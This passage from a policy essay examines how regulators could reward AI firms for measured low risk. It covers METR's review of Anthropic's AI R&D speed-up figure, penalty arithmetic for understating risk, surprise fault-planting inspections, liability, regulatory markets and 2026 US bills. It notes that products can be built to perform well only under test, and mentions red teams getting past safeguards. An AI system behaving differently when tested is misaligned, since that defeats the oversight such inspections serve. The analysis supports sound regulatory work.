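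Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

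In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and said it expected changes to the public version.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the speed-up, which METR put at about 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But "less than two" suggests that the company was below its threshold, while "roughly two" suggests that it might have reached it. Anthropic did not need to give a false number to make its position look safer than it did in its private analysis. The speed of research is much easier to measure than the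 probability of a disaster, so estimates of rare harm leave even more room for favourable wording.

Outside review is the obvious remedy, and it partly worked here. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, and METR published its disagreement. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A government assessor with a duty of secrecy could see the same material and question it without publishing it, but would need staff who understood it.

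### Decisions that present estimates can support

Estimates with wide ranges can still settle clear cases. Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly chance of a serious accident of up to 1 in 1,000:

| Estimated range | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The system is within the limit even if the highest estimate is right |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | The estimate cannot settle the matter |
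| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | The system exceeds the limit even if the lowest estimate is right |

In the middle case, the regulator could ask for more evidence or allow only limited use until it arrives. The first conclusion needs more caution than the last, because any hazards the estimate missed can only add to the risk. The regulator should draw that conclusion only after an outside assessor has checked the range.

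Estimates can also help a developer decide what to fix. If Firm A's tests miss 24 per cent of planted faults, better testing is worth paying for even if nobody knows the yearly chance of an accident to within a factor of ten. The same evidence can show whether a new version is safer than the old one, as long as the update affects only steps that the firm can test. And if an estimate rises suddenly, for example because a red team has found a quick way past the safeguards, that is a good reason to restrict access before anyone has agreed on the total risk.

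Current estimates are not good enough to rank rival systems whose ranges overlap heavily, or to compare one system's biological risk with another's cyberattack risk. A regulator could not easily fix this by requiring one approved method. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field has no stable scientific consensus, and that some emerging practices conflict with established ways of managing risk.

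The third premise therefore does not yet hold for rare disasters. Assessors often disagree by a factor of ten or more, and too little harm has occurred to test their predictions. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions in advance for things that can be checked sooner, such as the results of trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI. Until such predictions have a good record, a regulator would have little justification for treating Firm B better than Firm A because Firm B's median estimate is half of Firm A's.

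## Ways to tie rewards to measured risk

A regulator that wanted to reward Firm B for having safer software would have to decide what the reward is, who measures the risk, and what happens to a firm that reports a false figure. There are at least six ways to do it:

| Design | What earns the credit | Who measures | Main cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval below a risk limit | An estimate under the limit | The firm, a licensed assessor or the government | Delays, and safe products that can't prove they are safe | Shade the estimate until it passes |
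| Legal protection for good results | A low rate of harm | An outside certifier | Weaker claims for injured people | Choose a lenient certifier |
| Liability and insurance | Few successful claims | Courts and insurers | Lawsuits and premiums | Make harm hard to trace |
| Licensed private regulators | Meeting a government target | A regulator the firm pays | Fees, and officials to supervise the regulators | Hide a dangerous product in a good average |
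| Management duties with outside review | A sound process | Expert reviewers | Scarce staff | Write good plans that nobody follows |
| Mixed design | A few proven safeguards and an acceptable total risk | The firm, with an outside assessor checking | Two kinds of inspection | Seek exemptions on thin evidence |

### When it pays to understate risk

Suppose a provider with a yearly turnover of €1 billion would gain €10 million by reporting a low risk figure instead of its honest one, perhaps because the honest one would delay a launch. If the firm cares only about money and keeps the gain whatever happens, understating the risk pays when:

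gain > chance of detection × penalty

Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets authorities fine a firm that gives them or a notified body misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €10 million. If the firm gains €10 million by misleading them and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected fine is only €500,000. The fine would have to be €200 million, a fifth of the firm's turnover, to remove the expected profit.

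The firm may also have breached its main duties as a provider, for which the maximum fine here is 3 per cent of turnover, or €30 million. An authority can also order the product off the market, so the firm might lose the whole gain if it is caught. The table shows the expected profit from understating risk in that case, which is (1 − chance of detection) × gain − chance of detection × fine.

| Fine | 5% chance of detection | 25% | 50% |
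|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €9 million | €5 million | €0 |
| €30 million | €8 million | €0 | −€10 million |
| €190 million | €0 | −€40 million | −€90 million |

The calculation omits lawsuits, lost customers and employees who would refuse to sign a false figure, all of which make honesty more attractive. It also omits understatement that breaks no rule, such as picking the most favourable of several defensible assumptions. Some of the German banks' low estimates may have arisen this way, and larger fines would do little to prevent it.

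### Making false figures easier to catch

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection by checking some of a firm's claims. Suppose a firm reports that its tests miss 10 per cent of faulty updates when they really miss 24 per cent. An inspector plants 100 faults without warning and fails the firm if its tests miss 16 or more. The firm would fail about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent if its claim were true. If inspectors chose a quarter of firms at random each year, the chance of detection would be close to 25 per cent, and a €30 million fine would remove almost all the profit from lying.

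Inspectors who plant faults in updates should do so without warning, because a product can be designed to perform well only during tests. Volkswagen's cars, for example, ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. But planted faults don't improve the guesses about attackers that dominate estimates of catastrophic misuse, because inspectors can't test how real attackers would behave this way.

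Independent measurement also guards against a firm's honest optimism about its own risks, because the assessor chooses the assumptions. It works best if the regulator collects the fee and assigns the assessor, so that the firm can't choose a lenient one. A government tester is not necessarily independent either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester that answers to politicians who favour or oppose a launch could be as biased as one that answers to the firm.

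Incident disclosure lets a regulator compare the harm a firm predicted with the harm that occurred. But a firm that loses credit for every injury it reports may stop looking for injuries. Hospitals and patients therefore need a way to report directly to the regulator, and the regulator has to penalize a firm more for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

Some American lawmakers have proposed much larger penalties. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If courts treated a false figure as a continuing violation, the maximum would reach $200 million after 200 days. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would then be $10 million, enough to cancel a gain of that size. Such a fine could ruin a firm over an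 honest mistake, so courts may be reluctant to impose it.

### Approval below a risk limit

Approval is the only one of these rewards that can keep a dangerous product off the market. But a single limit treats products with nearly the same risk very differently. If the limit were 20 injuries per 100,000 patients, a firm with a rate of 21 could not sell its product at all, while a firm with a rate of 19 could sell to everyone. Firms just above the limit would have the strongest reason to understate their injuries, and firms well below it would have no reason to improve. A regulator could instead allow use on 1,000 patients, then 10,000, then everyone, as evidence accumulates.

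A licence does not necessarily reward low risk. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept advanced AI systems out of commerce until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme. The programme would have tried to find vulnerabilities in each system, but it would also have examined the system's training data and weights, which do not measure harm.

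The United States already has an informal version of approval, in which developers learn what is acceptable by negotiating with officials. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch in July 2026.

### Legal protection for good results

Texas gives some legal protection to firms that follow a recognised framework. A results-based version would protect firms whose products have a good record.

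The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813, which would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the system. By May, lawmakers had reduced this reward to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The private bodies would have written the safety standards, so the reward would have depended on low harm only if they chose to measure harm.

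The bill then changed again. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version with a state commission and "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The bill passed its final votes 67 to 6 and 39 to 0 on 30 August (LegiScan, *Independent verification organizations*, 2026) and became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and does not list protection from lawsuits among the things the bill does, so California seems to have kept the assessors but dropped that protection as a reward.

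There was good reason to retreat from immunity, which would leave a patient injured by Firm B's software to bear the cost, even though the software's average injury rate is low. A presumption is fairer because the patient could still show that Firm B had ignored a known fault. A results-based law could grant the presumption only while an outside party counted fewer injuries than under current practice. Nobody has such a count for catastrophes, so for the most powerful models the protection would again depend on safeguards or estimates.

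### Liability and insurance

Liability does not require estimating risk in advance, because courts award compensation after injuries occur. Suppose Firms A and B each sell dosing software that serves 100,000 patients a year, and each injury justifies €200,000 in compensation. If Firm A's software injures 30 patients a year and Firm B's injures 10, Firm A would owe €6 million and Firm B €2 million. Firm A could save up to €4 million a year by becoming as safe as Firm B.

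But if only one injury in ten leads to a successful claim, Firm A would save just €400,000, and an improvement costing €1 million a year would no longer be worthwhile. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. That would make a developer's savings better match the harm it prevents, though it can't help a patient who never learns that software caused the injury.

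Liability also charges a firm for the harm it causes without crediting it for the harm it prevents. If doctors working alone would have injured 50 patients, and only 30 are injured with Firm A's software, the firm still pays for those 30 and gets no credit for the 20 injuries prevented. It may benefit indirectly, because a hospital might pay more for the software if it expects fewer claims against its own doctors.

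An insurer with enough past claims can estimate expected losses and price them before anyone is hurt. Insurers might soon have enough claims for dosing errors. They have too few for new kinds of AI, so they have to use other evidence, and have tried both tests and safeguards. Munich Re, which began insuring the performance of AI models in 2018, relies on statistical testing of the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links insurance to certification against its own standard, which combines a list of required safeguards with repeated testing. A premium is therefore not always based on measured risk, and a firm might lower it by adding a safeguard that does nothing for patients.

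### Private regulators with public targets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private companies, as regulators, to work out how to achieve them. AI firms would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. For example, a government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve, and a private regulator might build software to sample the bank's transactions automatically. To get a licence, the regulator would have to show that its methods achieve the government's target.

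The proposal responds to two weaknesses in present rules: legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed requirements for AI, and the industry bodies that have it are not accountable to voters. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how much harm is acceptable, and they expect competition to lead regulators to fund better ways of measuring that harm. They listed affiliations with OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that such a scheme would regulate.

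Competition could also favour lenient regulators, because firms would choose and pay them. The government would counter this by revoking the licences of regulators that miss the target. Suppose the target is an average of no more than 20 injuries per 100,000 patients across a regulator's clients. A regulator with nine clients at 10 injuries each could still take on one with 100, because the average would be 19 if all ten served equal numbers of patients. The target would therefore have to apply to each product as well.

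Revoking licences works only if the government can see the results. A regulator that was too lenient about biological weapons might keep its licence for decades before anything went wrong. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance, and these markets seem unsuited to rare catastrophes.

### Management duties as "leashes"

Hadfield and Clark think their approach would regulate AI more effectively than management duties, which make a firm keep studying and controlling its AI. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, defend those duties as the best main approach. They compare the duties to a leash, which lets a dog explore while the walker keeps hold. They compare fixed rules about particular designs or results to guardrails, which suit a road whose course is known.

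Coglianese and Crum mainly argue that AI varies too much for uniform rules. A tool that screens for skin cancer, a social media feed and a chatbot cause different harms for different reasons, and retraining can change any of them. Regulators also know less about these systems than developers do. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race in AI models. A model could still discriminate by relying on postcodes, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it did.

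This is persuasive for general-purpose models, but it doesn't rule out using measured results for other systems. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tools, such as an AI braking system that has to stop a car as well as any other brake. Dosing software is similarly narrow. Their definition of guardrails also covers only micro rules, not a target for a system's total harm. But if a chatbot has too many uses for one test to cover, analysts will also struggle to add up its total harm.

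A duty to manage risk is only useful if it is firmly enforced. Otherwise, an AI firm could satisfy it with procedures alone, as some certified Danish workplaces may have done. A strong outside reviewer could repeat a sample of the firm's tests, interview the engineers who doubted the results, and refuse approval. Britain's offshore regulator has staff who can do this for oil platforms, but few governments have enough people who could do it for AI.

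### The American bills of late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
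|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
| Closest design | Private regulators and management duties | Approval | Approval, with liability added |
| Status | July version in committee, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

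The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains the most explicit test of total risk. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways the bill lists. A verifier that found an imminent danger would have to alert the government within 72 hours.

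This test weighs benefits, as Ebers wants the EU to do, but it would allow more than a test of net risk reduction would. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass if it were expected to bring $5 billion in benefits. The people who might die might not share in those benefits, and the developer could exaggerate the model's benefits as well as its safety.

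The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them. Such a limit acts on a possible cause of danger and would apply whether or not anyone could measure the risk. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

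None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on several subjects it covers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

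None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the July version waiting in House committees, and the bill's original Republican co-leader has not formally joined the revised version. According to Targeted News Service, the MONITOR Act was introduced on 3 December, a month before the present Congress ends and unpassed bills lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The White House is moving faster, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

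### Small firms and legal certainty

Rewards for measured results favour firms with many customers. Suppose a start-up's dosing software has been used on 5,000 patients without an injury. By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above 60 per 100,000, twice Firm A's rate. To show that its rate was no higher than 10 per 100,000, the start-up would need 30,000 patients without an injury. A product whose true rate was 10 per 100,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of treating that many without one.

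*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a Mercatus Center paper, generally prefers results-based rules but cites the related concern that small firms bear the cost of searching for ways to comply. Some of these firms would rather have instructions. The paper replies that requiring specific technologies can also be unfair, because it guarantees their sellers a market. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by letting a small firm follow a list of safeguards until it has enough patients to be judged on results.

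Lower penalties for small firms create a different problem, because the expected fine can be small. The AI Act caps their fines at the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €200,000 for misleading information. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €10,000. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves most small firms out, since its duties begin with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending.

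Firms of any size want to know in advance what will pass. Montgomery and colleagues quote a saying from the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe", which is too vague for an engineer to use. Detailed standards can also leave firms uncertain. Montgomery and colleagues describe how American emissions tests grew so detailed over decades that engine makers employ teams to interpret them, and the regulator can still threaten to withhold a certificate from a firm whose experts think it has passed.

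Precise tests are easier to game, while surprise tests leave firms less sure of the result. As a workable compromise, the regulator could run tests like school examinations, publishing the subject, scoring method and pass mark but keeping the questions secret.

### A mixed design

A regulator could combine several of these ideas for dosing software. It would require a few safeguards that good studies support, such as the limit on tenfold overdoses. An outside assessor would check the firm's estimate of overall residual risk, and the regulator would compare that estimate with later injuries. A firm could drop a required safeguard by showing that it added no protection.

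That last permission would keep the list from becoming cluttered, but gathering the evidence for it can require very large studies. Suppose Firm B, with 10 injuries per 100,000 patients, wants to drop a warning message. It compares hospitals with and without the message and wants an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a harmful effect with 95 per cent confidence. It needs about 124,000 patients in each group to rule out a doubling of injuries, and about 3.1 million in each to rule out an increase of a fifth.

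Firm B would do better to measure something more common than injuries, such as how many planted overdoses reach a pharmacist. It would also have to test the message together with any other safeguards it planned to drop, in case they duplicate one another.

Montgomery and colleagues warn that rules letting firms substitute another method or apply for a waiver add uncertainty and search costs, and bring less innovation than a true performance standard. Publishing each substitution or waiver decision with its evidence would help, because later firms could rely on it. The burden of proof should stay with the firm, especially for safeguards that might stop a failure nobody has predicted. Firms also shouldn't be allowed to drop records that injured patients may need, such as Firm A's audit log.
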